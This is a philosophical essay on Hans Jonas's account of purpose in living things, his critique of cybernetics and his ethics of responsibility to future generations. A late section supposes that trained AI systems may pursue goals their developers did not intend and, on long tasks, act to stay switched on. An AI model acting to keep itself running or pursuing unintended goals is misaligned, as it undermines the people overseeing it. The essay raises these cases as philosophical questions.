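
Each of us feels only our own hunger, but Jonas drew a conclusion about lizards and single cells. *Projection or encounter* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs his reasoning.

Jonas first needed the premise that human purposes are real. He argued that nobody can consistently deny it, because anyone who argues against purposes is trying to convince someone, which is itself a purpose. His main target was epiphenomenalism, the view that thoughts are by-products of the brain and have no effects. If it were true, good arguments could never be the reason anyone believed it. This is a strong reply to epiphenomenalists, but it does not work against materialists who say that thoughts are brain processes and therefore have effects. Jonas also argued that a by-product that takes no energy from its cause would violate the conservation of energy. This argument fails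 because such a by-product would leave the total energy unchanged.

Jonas also had to show that science has not already ruled out purposes in other creatures. He pointed out that physicists leave ends aside as a matter of method. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward accuse him of an unscientific attachment to human ways of seeing, and Hverven and Netland reply that these critics have treated a choice of method as a finding. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that organisms have purposes. If biologists can explain everything an organism does without mentioning ends, someone who believes in ends still has to say what they add.

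The most disputed step in Jonas's argument is the one from ourselves to other living things. The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that Jonas first identifies life by an outward process, metabolism, and then reads his own inner life into it, though nothing in that process justifies this. Jonas's best answer is in a later essay, "Change and Permanence", where he denies that we begin with our own minds and then project them onto others. He argues that we come to know that we have minds by dealing with other people, and that animals too recognize greed or aggression in another creature's eyes. In *Organism and Freedom* he described how we tickle a lizard with a stalk of grass to find out whether it is alive. We expect a living thing to do something even before we know any biology.

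This helps a good deal with lizards but hardly at all with bacteria, which no one encounters in this way. Even the lizard case is uncertain, because Hverven and Netland concede that a few pages later Jonas says we observe only the lizard's motions and know sensation from within only in ourselves. That is close to what Barbaras accuses him of. Hverven and Netland also criticize Jonas for ranking other creatures by how much they resemble human beings.

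### Natural selection and the appearance of purpose

Many biologists would say that this effort is unnecessary, because natural selection explains why organisms look purposive. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood and the animals that had them left descendants. Bacteria swim toward sugar today because those that did so in the past outbred those that did not, and this explanation does not require any bacterium to want sugar. Natural selection also explains the spawning salmon, which Jonas's account does not.

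Vogel quotes the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who also concluded that evolution has no direction. Selection adapts organisms to local conditions, and a parasite that has degenerated into little more than a bag of tissue may be as well adapted as the most complex mammal. On this view, we cannot learn from nature what our lives mean.

Jonas accepted evolution, and he saw selection as a logical consequence of competition and variation. But he thought Darwin's theory contained "the germ of its own overcoming". Descartes could treat animals as machines because he made the human mind the single exception in a mechanical world. Once we know that we descend from animals, that exception is hard to defend. Either our minds are mechanical too, which Jonas believed he had ruled out, or our ancestors already had some inwardness. He therefore used the theory that seemed to complete materialism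 to restore feeling and striving to the rest of nature, and he saw no place for them to start except the beginning of life.

Gould's parasite is a good objection to Jonas's further belief that evolution shows progress toward greater freedom and richer experience, but not to the idea that the parasite has an interest in staying alive.

The argument from descent gives us strong reason to think that near relatives such as chimpanzees feel something, but little reason to think that distant ones such as yeast do. A trait can develop gradually without having been present in some small degree from the start. We have backbones, for example, but descend from creatures that had none.

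The same reasoning extends past the first cell to the lifeless matter that cells came from. In his last writings Jonas accepted this and supposed that matter had carried the possibility of inwardness, and even something like a longing for life, since the Big Bang. Yet he had criticized the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who ascribed feeling to the most elementary events, for making the difference between living and lifeless things one of degree and so leaving no room for death. *A Greater Freedom* challenges Jonas on this point with an example from Aristotle's theory of change. If matter becomes alive as an acorn becomes an oak, it already has something of life in it, and Jonas is close to Whitehead. If it becomes alive as an oak becomes a chair, something outside it must cause the change, and dualism returns. Jonas could have avoided both conclusions by saying that purposes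 arise when matter organizes itself in the right way, but then caring would come from what does not care, which he had already refused to believe in his essay on nihilism.

Sachs also reports an objection to Millikan's side. Selection can explain why a trait spread, but it cannot explain why there are organisms that maintain themselves, because it works on organisms that already do. The objection is fair for modern species but less so for the origin of life, since molecules that copy themselves with variations may be enough for selection to begin.

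### Inner evidence

Jonas and a Darwinian such as Gould could agree on everything observable about a bacterium from outside, but they disagree about whether hunger and fear, as we feel them, are evidence about nature. A Darwinian can treat these feelings as one more trait for selection to explain, one that gives us no insight into other organisms. For Jonas, a human being is a piece of nature that can be observed from within, and ignoring what we observe there discards data. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes him as accepting this inner evidence while also deferring to well-established scientific facts. In his late essay "Evolution and Freedom" (in Czech translation, *Evoluce a svoboda*), Jonas says that biology's own rules require it to ignore the inner side of life, so life becomes more of a riddle once its material side has been explained.

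Jonas seems to be right that feelings belong in a description of nature. But our inner experience is evidence only about creatures like us, not about bacteria. Sachs would let biologists set this evidence aside and define purpose by self-maintenance alone. They can test that definition, and it covers every cell. But under it, a thing can have purposes even if nothing matters to it, which makes Jonas's later step from purpose to value harder to justify.

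Pommier (2017), in *Hans Jonas's Biological Philosophy*, asks whether Jonas's biology is metaphysics or phenomenology, a description of how life appears to us. Phenomenology may be enough for an animal that cowers or attacks, but Jonas was doing metaphysics when he wrote about the single cell.

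## Whether machines can have purposes

In the 1940s a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists found a way to put purpose back into nature without appealing to inner experience. They treated purpose as a pattern of behaviour that an observer can recognize from outside, in a cat or in a machine. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named their field **cybernetics** in 1948 and described it as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought it had sent the old quarrel over whether life needs a special vital force to "the limbo of badly posed questions".

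Sachs quotes a passage in which Jonas grants that cybernetics, if it worked, would be the first unified account of reality since Aristotle, because it would apply a single set of concepts to both matter and mind. It would close the split that Jonas had traced from the Gnostics to Heidegger, without needing his philosophy of the organism.

### Purpose seen from outside

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short philosophical paper with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

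In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object through its input (outside events that change it) and its output (changes it makes in its surroundings), ignoring its inner organization. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" in space or time with something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object corrects its behaviour using signals from the goal that indicate how far off it still is.

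| Example | Their verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | Purposeless | Its makers want random results |
| Clock | Orderly but not purposeful | Its movement strives toward no particular final condition |
| Gun | Useful for a purpose, but without one in its working | One can also fire it at random |
| Snake striking at a frog | Purposeful, without feedback | The strike is too fast for any signal to correct it |
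| Amoeba following a stimulus | Teleological, without prediction | It follows the source but does not anticipate its path |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Purposeful in its own working | Signals from the target steer it |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Teleological, with prediction | It runs to where the mouse is going to be |

This definition removed the main reason scientists had come to distrust purposes, which was that they took them to be future events that cause present ones. The torpedo's rudder is moved by its present deviation from the target, not by a future event, and the whole process can be as deterministic as that of any other machine.

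The comparison also produced a medical hypothesis. A badly damped feedback device overshoots its target, corrects too strongly, overshoots on the other side and swings wider and wider until it misses altogether. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether anything similar happens to people, and Rosenblueth recognized the description at once. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can sit still without trouble. But if he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

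Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that animals and machines differ inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins, and machines largely of metal. A television set builds up its picture by scanning one point after another very fast, while the eye uses millions of receptors at once. But they had found no characteristic that one group has and the other completely lacks.

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined their terms one by one. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that by their definition an object that stands still among moving ones is behaving, and that they never say what they mean by "correlation". The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science carried his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to nearly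 everything they wrote. They imagined a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of sensors and controls is steering.

The example of the man on the road is a good argument that one can predict and evade a pursuer without knowing whether it wants anything, but not that a set of controls wants something. Taylor answered that we find goals in lifeless things only by tacitly bringing in human purposes, and that a person does not have to watch his own behaviour to learn what he is after. In his view, purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, though neither has to be conscious. Nahas (2025) points out in *Organisms as Agents* that Rosenblueth and Wiener, to be consistent, now counted the movements of a compass needle and of a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful,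 though passive. But if a compass needle has a purpose, the word no longer describes what makes a cat different from a falling stone.

### Death as a goal

Jonas presented his "Critique of Cybernetics" in January 1953, published it that summer and later included it in *The Phenomenon of Life*. From the start he distrusted the vocabulary of cybernetics, which Nahas quotes him as calling "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical". The ambiguity makes it easy to switch between describing a machine and describing its maker. Engineers apply a word for human behavior to a torpedo when they say it "seeks" its target, and then use the torpedo to explain human seeking.

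Jonas's simplest objection is that a goal cannot be merely a final condition, because every process that ends has one. An animal's life ends in death, and an isolated physical system ends in the state of greatest entropy, where all differences have evened out and nothing more can happen. If a final condition were enough to make a goal, death would be the goal of every animal and maximum entropy the goal of the universe, even though an organism works against both all its life.

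The cyberneticians had tried to exclude such cases. They said that a clock has no goal because there is no final condition toward which its movement "strives". But a clock that nobody winds eventually stops with its hands at a definite place on the dial, which is a final condition. Only the word "strives" excludes it, and striving is what they had set out to define. Their narrower definition, based on negative feedback, does exclude death as a goal, because nothing in an animal measures its distance from death and corrects its course toward it.

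A pendulum is harder to exclude. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which plainly has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which plainly does not. If someone pushes the pendulum aside, a force pulls it back, and the force increases with the displacement. Seen from outside, the pendulum seems to correct its error. An engineer can truthfully object that it contains no sensor or signal, but only by looking inside, which the method of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) rules out. Bedau argues that such accounts leave out value, since grubs are good for the woodpecker but nothing is good for the pendulum. Jonas held a similar view.

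### The patient, the pilot and the commander

Jonas also argued that the example of the patient with the shaking hand counts against the view it was meant to support. The hand and the badly damped machine may trace the same curve, but the patient wants to drink. He had this purpose before he moved and still has it after spilling the water, so it cannot be the same thing as the control of his movement. He has also failed at something he was trying to do, whereas the machine has done what its construction makes it do and has disappointed only its engineer.

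A cybernetician can answer that a machine also has a standard of failure, because it measures its error against a set value, but that standard changes with the machine's wiring. If someone wires a light-following machine wrongly, so that it steers away from the light, it corrects itself just as reliably in the other direction, and nothing in it marks the new setting as wrong. Nahas makes the same complaint against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who argued in 1974 that a genetic program explains why organisms pursue goals. If the program sets the goal, even a fatal mutation just gives the embryo a new goal. An organism's standard does not change with its wiring, because the organism dies if it falls too far short of it.

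The French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who criticized cybernetics in the same period, helps explain what happens in such a patient. He held that illness exists because people feel ill, before any doctor compares them with an average. The patient will find other ways of drinking and avoid what he can no longer manage, setting himself new norms, while the oscillating machine keeps correcting itself by the same rule that makes it oscillate.

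Jonas next imagines a man inside the torpedo, steering it. Nobody supposes that the pilot and his vehicle have merged "into one purposive whole". The purpose is his, and it leaves the vehicle when he does. Then engineers replace him with a target-seeking mechanism. The cyberneticians must now say that the purpose lies in the sensors, the rudder and the connection between them, and so in the vehicle as a whole. Jonas asks how it got there. The mechanism steers as the pilot did, but the pilot steered only as a means of sinking a ship, and he wanted to sink it because of other things he cared about, down to what Jonas calls "the ends by which we live".

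The example proves that steering by feedback is not sufficient for having a goal, because a man can steer well toward a target that means nothing to him. It does not prove that the torpedo has no purpose, because Jonas only assumes that the pilot's own purpose is something more than sensors, muscles and the connections between them, and a cybernetician would deny this. If surgeons replaced the pilot's nerve cells one at a time with devices that did the same work, it would be hard to say when he lost his purpose.

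The pilot may be acting under orders. Jonas allows that a commander can treat the pilot as a tool, and the feedback description then fits the pilot fairly well, since someone else has chosen the target and he only corrects the course. But the purpose is now the commander's, and the cyberneticians have not explained that one either. If the commander also has orders, the same question arises about whoever gave them, until we reach someone who wants the result for reasons of his own. Unlike a torpedo, even an obedient pilot keeps ends of his own, which is why armies have courts martial.

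Jonas distinguishes between **serving a purpose** and **having a purpose**. A thing serves a purpose when someone uses it for an end, and it has a purpose when the end is its own. Kant had drawn a similar line between tools, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, whose parts are means and ends for one another. Nahas argues that the first kind of purpose depends on the second. A knife is for cutting because somebody cuts with it, so not all purposes can be like the knife's. Explaining organisms on the model of artefacts therefore presupposes an agent who makes and uses artefacts.

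### The theorist's own purpose

Jonas also argued that cyberneticians exempt themselves from their own theory without saying so. A cybernetician describes other people as feedback systems, but he regards his own paper as an attempt to find out the truth, not as an output that reduces an error signal.

The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues supports Jonas, because it bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, we choose the purpose and the body finds the movements, which they call a physiological fact, not an interpretation. So they begin from the inner evidence that Jonas relied on, though their method admits only inputs and outputs. They could answer that inner awareness is merely where we got the concept, just as we got the concept of heat from feeling warm, and that science may then redefine it. This is a fair answer, but physicists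 could show that the motion of molecules accounts for what we had called heat, including why a fire feels warm, while the cyberneticians had no such account of wanting a drink.

### What the torpedo lacks

Cyberneticians describe an animal as a system that senses and moves, with feedback between the two. Jonas thought they had left out need, which connects the sensing to the moving. An animal looks for food and goes after it because it is hungry, and it is hungry because it exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. A torpedo has no such need, because it can sit idle on a rack and remain a torpedo. It gains nothing from hitting a ship, and the impact destroys it.

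The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby came close to agreeing. At a conference in 1952, he said that an organism's fundamental task is to keep itself alive. He compared its vital functions to the dials on a ship, whose readings must stay within certain limits. Nahas objects that the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That is a little too strong, since a ship may blow up if its boiler pressure runs too high. But a ship does not build and rebuild itself by keeping its boiler pressure steady, while an animal constantly does something like this by keeping its blood sugar steady.

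The cyberneticians did not respond to these criticisms. They had little contact with their critics, according to Nahas, and after their last main conference, in 1953, the programme split into separate fields, including artificial intelligence. The more serious replies to Jonas came later, from philosophers and theoretical biologists.

### Purpose without need

Ruth Millikan's account derives the function of a heart from natural selection, without appealing to need. It also answers the argument from the patient, because it provides a standard of failure that no designer has set. A heart that stops pumping is failing at its function whether or not anyone minds.

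Someone who accepts this account has little reason to limit it to organisms. Developers train an AI system by adjusting its internal settings in many small steps and keeping the adjustments that improve its score. If a history of selection can give a heart a function, training can probably give one to the system or its parts, at least if Millikan's followers accept training as a form of selection.

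But to have a function is to serve something. The heart serves the animal and has no ends of its own. Jonas was asking whether the animal has ends, and a history of selection explains only why it has the parts it has. Millikan's followers may reply that there is no further question, but then they have given up the idea of having a purpose and kept only the idea of serving one. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes a similar dispute over whether selection accounts make purpose a respectable part of nature or reduce it to a by-product of evolution.

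### Circles that make themselves

Sachs replies differently. He thinks Jonas was right that the cyberneticians' feedback cannot explain purpose, but wrong to conclude that no circular process can. He argues that the organizational approach, developed by Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues, does explain it.

Its central notion is the constraint, a structure that channels a process by reducing the number of ways it can go. The wall of an artery, for example, makes blood flow in one direction instead of spreading through the tissue. But the cells of the wall need the oxygen the blood brings, so the artery also depends on the flow it channels, and on the heart, the lungs and much else. Moreno and Mossio say that a system has closure when every constraint both depends on another constraint and helps to maintain another, so that together they keep one another in existence. The system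 must also stay open to energy and matter from outside, which its constraints use to renew themselves, or it would run down.

Sachs derives Jonas's needful freedom from this description. An organism is free in that it can withstand many changes around it, because its constraints sustain one another. It is also needy, because renewing those constraints takes a constant supply of energy and matter. An organism's circular process produces the structure it runs through, whereas the torpedo's feedback loop only passes information through a structure it did nothing to produce. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, conclude that a system like the organism has an end in the full sense, because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its own existence.

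This account is a large improvement on the cyberneticians' of 1943. It excludes the torpedo, the thermostat and the pendulum for much the same reason as Jonas, and biologists can investigate that reason. It handles chemistry less well. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) objects that autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, has the features that such theories treat as distinctive of life, although nobody thinks the chemicals have purposes. It adds that the theories cannot identify the ultimate beneficiary. Sachs himself admits that it is not entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn self-organizing chemistry into an organism. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, has since based purposiveness on regulatory control, so that an organism must also govern its own processes. This brings back something like the cyberneticians' feedback,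 but within a system that maintains itself.

Jonas would have pressed the question of who benefits. An organization that keeps itself going may persist without this being good for anyone. Jonas answered the question from our inner experience as organisms, which Sachs wants biologists to be able to do without. Whether one follows Jonas or Sachs depends partly on what one wants from an explanation of purpose. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs (2023) argue that the parties to the debate have overlooked their disagreement about this.

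### Varela's change of mind

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had faced the same choice before, and Varela later changed his mind. In 1972 they described a living thing as an autopoietic (self-producing) machine, a network of processes that continually produces its own components and boundary. They had learned much from the cyberneticians and still called organisms machines, but unlike them, they concluded that such machines differ fundamentally from those that produce something other than themselves. Even so, unlike Jonas, they considered talk of purpose dispensable, a convenience for the observer that explains nothing about how the organism works.

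Nahas takes this as a warning that one can describe the organization that makes life distinctive and still see no need for purposes. Sachs would reply that closure is already a purpose under another name. But then the two sides seem to disagree only about what to call closure, and Jonas's claim was about more than terminology.

Varela later read Jonas. In a 2002 paper, published a year after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber accepted that living things have purposes of their own. They kept the definition of autopoiesis unchanged, but they now accepted Jonas's argument from our own experience of purpose. Their paper brought Jonas into **enactivism**, a school of cognitive science that explains the mind by the activity of a living body in its surroundings.

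Di Paolo, another enactivist, saw that self-production alone is not enough for purpose, because a system either produces itself or falls apart, with no better or worse in between. He therefore also required adaptivity, meaning that an organism must register that it is drifting toward breakdown and act before it breaks down. This is a good correction to Jonas as well, since an organism that registered no danger before it died could hardly be said to care. Huffermann argues that enactivism departs from the original theory of autopoiesis on this question of purpose, and that on the enactive view even minimal life involves "sense-making", roughly the capacity to find things good or bad for oneself.

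Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward reasonably object that enactivists describe processes as purposive from the start instead of explaining how purposes arise from processes without them. Sachs agrees with them about science and recommends that enactivists use the organizational approach there, but leaves open whether a philosophy of nature still needs Jonas. Enactivists therefore face a dilemma about machines. If adaptive self-maintenance is enough for purpose, an engineer could in principle build a machine that has purposes, and our inner experience is irrelevant. But if only inner experience can establish that something has purposes, we cannot tell from a description of a machine's organization whether it has any.

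### Goals that nobody chose

Someone else set the torpedo's target. Developers of today's AI systems often do not program the goals directly. They reward a system for good results, and over many trials it settles into ways of acting that bring the reward. It may then pursue something its developers did not intend, devise intermediate steps, and try another route if the first is blocked.

Learning of this kind has made part of the criticism by Jonas's contemporaries out of date. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon held that a machine can adapt only by changing its relation to its surroundings, whereas a living being also solves problems by changing its own internal structure. Canguilhem thought that a machine has a single, fixed purpose. But a learning system does change its internal structure, and the same system may translate, write programs and plan a journey. Engineers have largely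 overcome the rigidity these critics described, but Jonas's objection still stands, because a machine can be flexible without needing anything.

Learned goals, however, complicate Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. If a system pursues an end that its developers never wanted, it is not serving their purpose, and so far nothing shows that the purpose is its own. The same was true of a wartime torpedo that circled back toward the submarine that fired it, since it steered accurately toward a result that nobody wanted. There is therefore another possibility, goal-directed behaviour whose goal belongs to no one, and it can still do a lot of harm.

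Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, propose an account of what makes a learned goal an organism's own. They describe a goal as a temporary state toward which the organism's sensing and moving converge, and they tie such goals, through chains of means and ends, to the maintenance of the organism as a whole. A fox's learned habit of going to a hen house is its own because the habit helps keep it alive. In an AI system, the chain ends at a reward or a user's request. The system does not maintain itself just because developers keep it when it is useful and discard it when it scores badly, any more than a thermostat maintains itself because people throw out faulty ones.

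A system with a long task may act to stay switched on because it cannot finish the task otherwise. It would then value its continued operation only as a means, while for Jonas's organism continued existence is the end and the tasks are the means. Human beings do not always fit this contrast. A woman who starves herself for a political cause puts the cause above her survival, and no one would say that the purpose is less her own. So whether a creature's goals are its own cannot depend on where survival ranks among them. Jonas can still say that the woman cares about the cause only because she is the kind of being for whom things can matter, and that she became such a being by being alive.

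### Building a creature that needs

The disagreement thus comes down to whether need is necessary for purpose, and whether anyone could build it.

A robot that returns to its charging station hardly qualifies as having purposes, because it is still a robot when its battery is empty. A computer program that earned money and paid for the machines it ran on would come closer, since its own activity would keep it running. Its dependence on others for electricity is no objection, since most people depend on others for food. A better objection is that someone could stop the program, store it as a file and restart it unchanged years later. Yet Jonas admitted that much the same is true of some seeds, and he did not deny that they are alive. The decisive difference is probably that the program would not make or repair any of the parts that run it, although robots that could do so are conceivable.

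Jonas cannot deny that a system has purposes because of what it is made of, since he located an organism's identity in its form. A device that continually rebuilt itself from material it had to find would meet his description of needful freedom even if it contained no carbon. Nor can he deny it purposes because engineers made it for their own use. Farmers breed cattle for use, but the cattle's hunger is still their own. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that the best model of a cat would be another cat, whether born or made in a laboratory. Jonas could have accepted this and added that the laboratory would then have made an animal rather than a machine.

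It is less certain that a being must have needs to have purposes. One can imagine a being that could not die but could feel pain or delight. Things would go well or badly for it, and it could surely want the pain to stop. Jonas might answer that feeling could only have arisen in creatures that had to struggle to exist. That may be how it arose on earth, but it doesn't show that feeling can't arise in another way. A being seems to have purposes of its own only if something can matter to it, and need is the only source of this that we know of.

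Present AI systems have no needs, which is good evidence, though not proof, that they have no purposes of their own. Their statements about their wishes are weak evidence that they do have purposes, because developers train them on the writing of people who have wishes. If a machine had an artificial metabolism, Jonas would lose his main reason for denying it purposes but would not gain a reason to grant it any. He could appeal to common descent in the case of bacteria, but a self-maintaining machine would share our kind of organization without sharing our ancestry. On Sachs's account, such a machine would have purposes because of its organization alone. Jonas, however, held that there is "no teleology without inwardness", and his critique of cybernetics offers no way to find out whether a machine has inwardness.

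## The new imperative and the duty to future generations

In his critique of cybernetics, Jonas asked whether machines can have purposes. Some twenty years later he turned to what powerful technology does to the people who have it. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, dates his closer work on ethics to the end of the 1960s, when he wrote about experiments on human subjects and the redefinition of death. In September 1972 he gave a plenary address to a congress of learned societies in religion in Los Angeles. In the printed version, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that technology had changed the nature of human action and that ethics therefore had to change too, not just by applying old rules to new cases. The address became the first chapter of *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*.

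### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. Man crosses the sea in winter, snares birds, yokes the bull and turns the soil year after year. Yet the Earth he ploughs is ageless, and the sea does not run out of fish. He builds cities, and whatever good or evil he does stays inside them. From this picture Jonas draws four features that he thinks all earlier ethics shared:

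- Technique, apart from medicine, was morally neutral. People could do nature no lasting harm, and they treated craft as a concession to need, not as the purpose of life.
- Moral questions arose only in people's dealings with one another and with themselves.
- Human nature was a constant that no one could remake.
- The good or evil of an act lay close to it in space and time. People left the long run to chance, fate or providence.

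The commandment to love one's neighbour fits this pattern, and so does Kant's rule never to treat a person merely as a means. In both, the agent and the other person live at the same time. A good will and some experience of life were therefore enough to act well. Kant said that ordinary people need no science to know their duty. Aristotle asked for much more judgement, but only about the situation at hand. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-performed act.

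Jonas tests his claim about "all earlier ethics" against three apparent exceptions in *El principio de responsabilidad* (Jonas, 1995), the Spanish translation of his book. A believer may give up earthly happiness to save his soul, but his acts do not cause his salvation. He tries to become worthy of it, mostly through justice and charity toward the people around him. A lawgiver such as Solon wants his constitution to last, but he expects what makes it good now to keep it good later, since human nature does not change. Only the Marxist revolutionary acts for a future that neither he nor his contemporaries will enjoy, and Jonas regards this as a modern idea that depends on the belief in progress.

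The list leaves out utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Loewe (2020), in *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad*, calls it probably the traditional doctrine best able to deal with the future. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already written that the interests of posterity should concern us as much as those of the living. So Jonas exaggerated when he said that earlier ethics did not even provide the principles for the new duties. His claim is more defensible if he means that earlier thinkers had little occasion to apply such principles to people centuries in the future.

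### Power that outruns foresight

Jonas's first evidence for the change is the damage that people did to nature and noticed only afterwards. They could now harm the whole biosphere, and so they were responsible for it. Even when people use technology for short-term ends, its effects spread across the globe and far into the future, and many are irreversible. The effects also accumulate, so people who act later face a different situation from those who acted first, and past experience is a poor guide. Eventually the accumulation may use up the conditions that made it possible.

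For example, a single car journey changes nothing measurable, but a century of journeys by hundreds of millions of drivers has helped to change the climate and left later drivers with suburbs, roads and an atmosphere that the first drivers did not know. No driver intended this, and none could have prevented it alone. Jonas therefore argues that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed", and that morality has to enter the making of things as public policy.

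Jonas thought that technology had also taken a new place in human life. People once made tools to meet definite needs and could then stop, but now each success requires further inventions to manage it and rewards the inventors with more power. He called this "positive feedback", a term from cybernetics, a field he had criticized. He feared that people would come to see increasing their power as humanity's vocation and neglect everything else they are capable of.

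Power on this scale creates a duty to know what it will do. But engineers can build a technology long before anyone can predict the effects of using it for a century, and Jonas saw no prospect of closing this gap. He made admitting ignorance a part of ethics, and in the book he proposed the heuristics of fear as a method for acting on it. He also asked whether the biosphere has a claim on us for its own sake, but he wrote his imperative with only humanity in view.

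### The four formulations and Kant

Jonas worded the new rule in four ways:

1. Act so that the effects of what you do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
2. Act so that those effects are "not destructive of the future possibility of such life".
3. "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
4. When you choose now, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

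As Loewe notes, these formulations do not quite coincide. A government could secure the "indefinite continuation of humanity" by preserving a drugged and docile species, which the words "genuine" and "wholeness" rule out. But scientists can investigate the conditions of survival much more easily than anyone can say what a genuine life is. The "wholeness" wording is the closest to Kant, because it concerns what a person wills as well as what he brings about.

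Kant's categorical imperative requires a person to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that he can will as a universal law. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break fails this test. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would not get him the loan. Jonas stresses that this "can" is logical, since the maxim would be self-defeating if everyone adopted it.

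A generation that lives well by sacrificing all later ones does not contradict itself in this way, because everyone alive could follow its rule until humanity came to an end. Jonas adds that sacrificing the present for the future involves no contradiction either. The only difference is that the series of generations then continues, and no rule of consistency within the series can establish that it ought to. In the book he gives the example of Achilles, who chose a short life of glory over a long and obscure one, counting on later people to tell of his deeds. According to Jonas, Achilles had the right to choose such a life for himself, but we have no right to choose it for humanity or even to risk it.

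Kant also addressed the individual, who had only to imagine everyone acting as he does. One person's lie does not in fact make lying universal, and the liar can apply the test immediately without knowing what will happen. Jonas's imperative applies to public policy. States and industries do not need to imagine their actions as universal, because the effects spread until they shape everyone's situation. Jonas therefore judges an action by its real consequences over time.

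Jonas picked the Kantian formula that best suits his contrast. In a note to *The Concept of Responsibility* (Jonas, 1981), he grants that Kant also had a principle with content, respect for persons as ends in themselves. Loewe argues from that principle that if human beings have dignity whenever they live, our duties extend beyond our contemporaries. Suppose generation A adopts an energy policy that will prevent generation B from having children. The children never exist and so cannot complain, but A has wronged B by taking away its choice to have them.

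This is a good argument, and it would forbid much of what Jonas feared. The two views differ in cases where nobody takes a choice away from anyone. If all living people freely decided to have no children, a Kantian would say that no one had been wronged. Loewe accepts this result, while Jonas thinks humanity would have failed in its first duty.

### That there be a humanity, and a genuine one

Jonas argues that a duty to future generations has to be independent of both rights and reciprocity. In his view, only what exists can make a claim, so people will have rights once they exist, but no one has a right to come into existence. On reciprocity, he mentions the joke "What has the future ever done for us?"

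Jonas first considers an easier argument for a duty to future generations. People will go on having children anyway, and those children will have a right to blame us if we have carelessly ruined the world or human nature. We could then ask only what we owe to the people who will exist, and leave aside whether humanity ought to exist. Jonas thinks this argument is correct, and perhaps enough in practice, but he gives two reasons why it is not enough in theory.

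A pessimist who expects terrible conditions may decide that it is irresponsible to have children. During the Hitler years, Jonas often heard desperate emigrant couples say that no one should bring children into such a world. Our descendants might also have no complaint, because we had made them content with a life without dignity. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's answer that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation". We cannot go by the wishes of later people, since we may have shaped those wishes ourselves. Jonas says that we have to look instead to their duty, and make sure that they are still capable of having one.

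The duty thus requires that humanity exist and that its life be genuine, which means above all that people can still take on responsibility. Jonas gives existence priority, but he holds that whatever reason there is for human beings to exist also rules out any way of life that would defeat that reason. Strictly speaking, he says, we are responsible for the "idea of man", which requires that there be people to embody it, and not for particular future persons.

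Jonas borrows Kant's terms, calling "If there are people in the future, we owe them such and such" a hypothetical imperative and "There must be people" a categorical one. He considers the second the only imperative that is truly categorical. Our duty to make later people's happiness possible is one of several things that follow from it.

### Parent and statesman

Jonas found one case in which people already accept a duty that does not depend on any return, the care of parents for a newborn child. Parents may hope for help in old age, but their care does not depend on it. He calls this relation "the archetype of all responsible action" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). *The Imperative of Responsibility* adds the statesman as the other "eminent" case. Parents' responsibility comes from nature, whereas a politician seeks responsibility by seeking power.

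Jonas compares the responsibilities of parents and statesmen in three respects. Parents are responsible for the whole child, from feeding to moral education, and a statesman for the whole life of a community, whereas a surgeon is responsible only for the operation. Neither parents nor statesmen can take a break. Both also have to think beyond their own time, parents because the child will have to live without them, and the statesman because he must leave it possible for others to govern after him.

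The comparison between parents and rulers does not extend to maturity. Parents aim to make their care unnecessary, but a people does not grow up as a child does, and Jonas treats talk of young and old nations as metaphor. He needs this limit because a ruler who saw his people as children would never have a reason to give up control over them.

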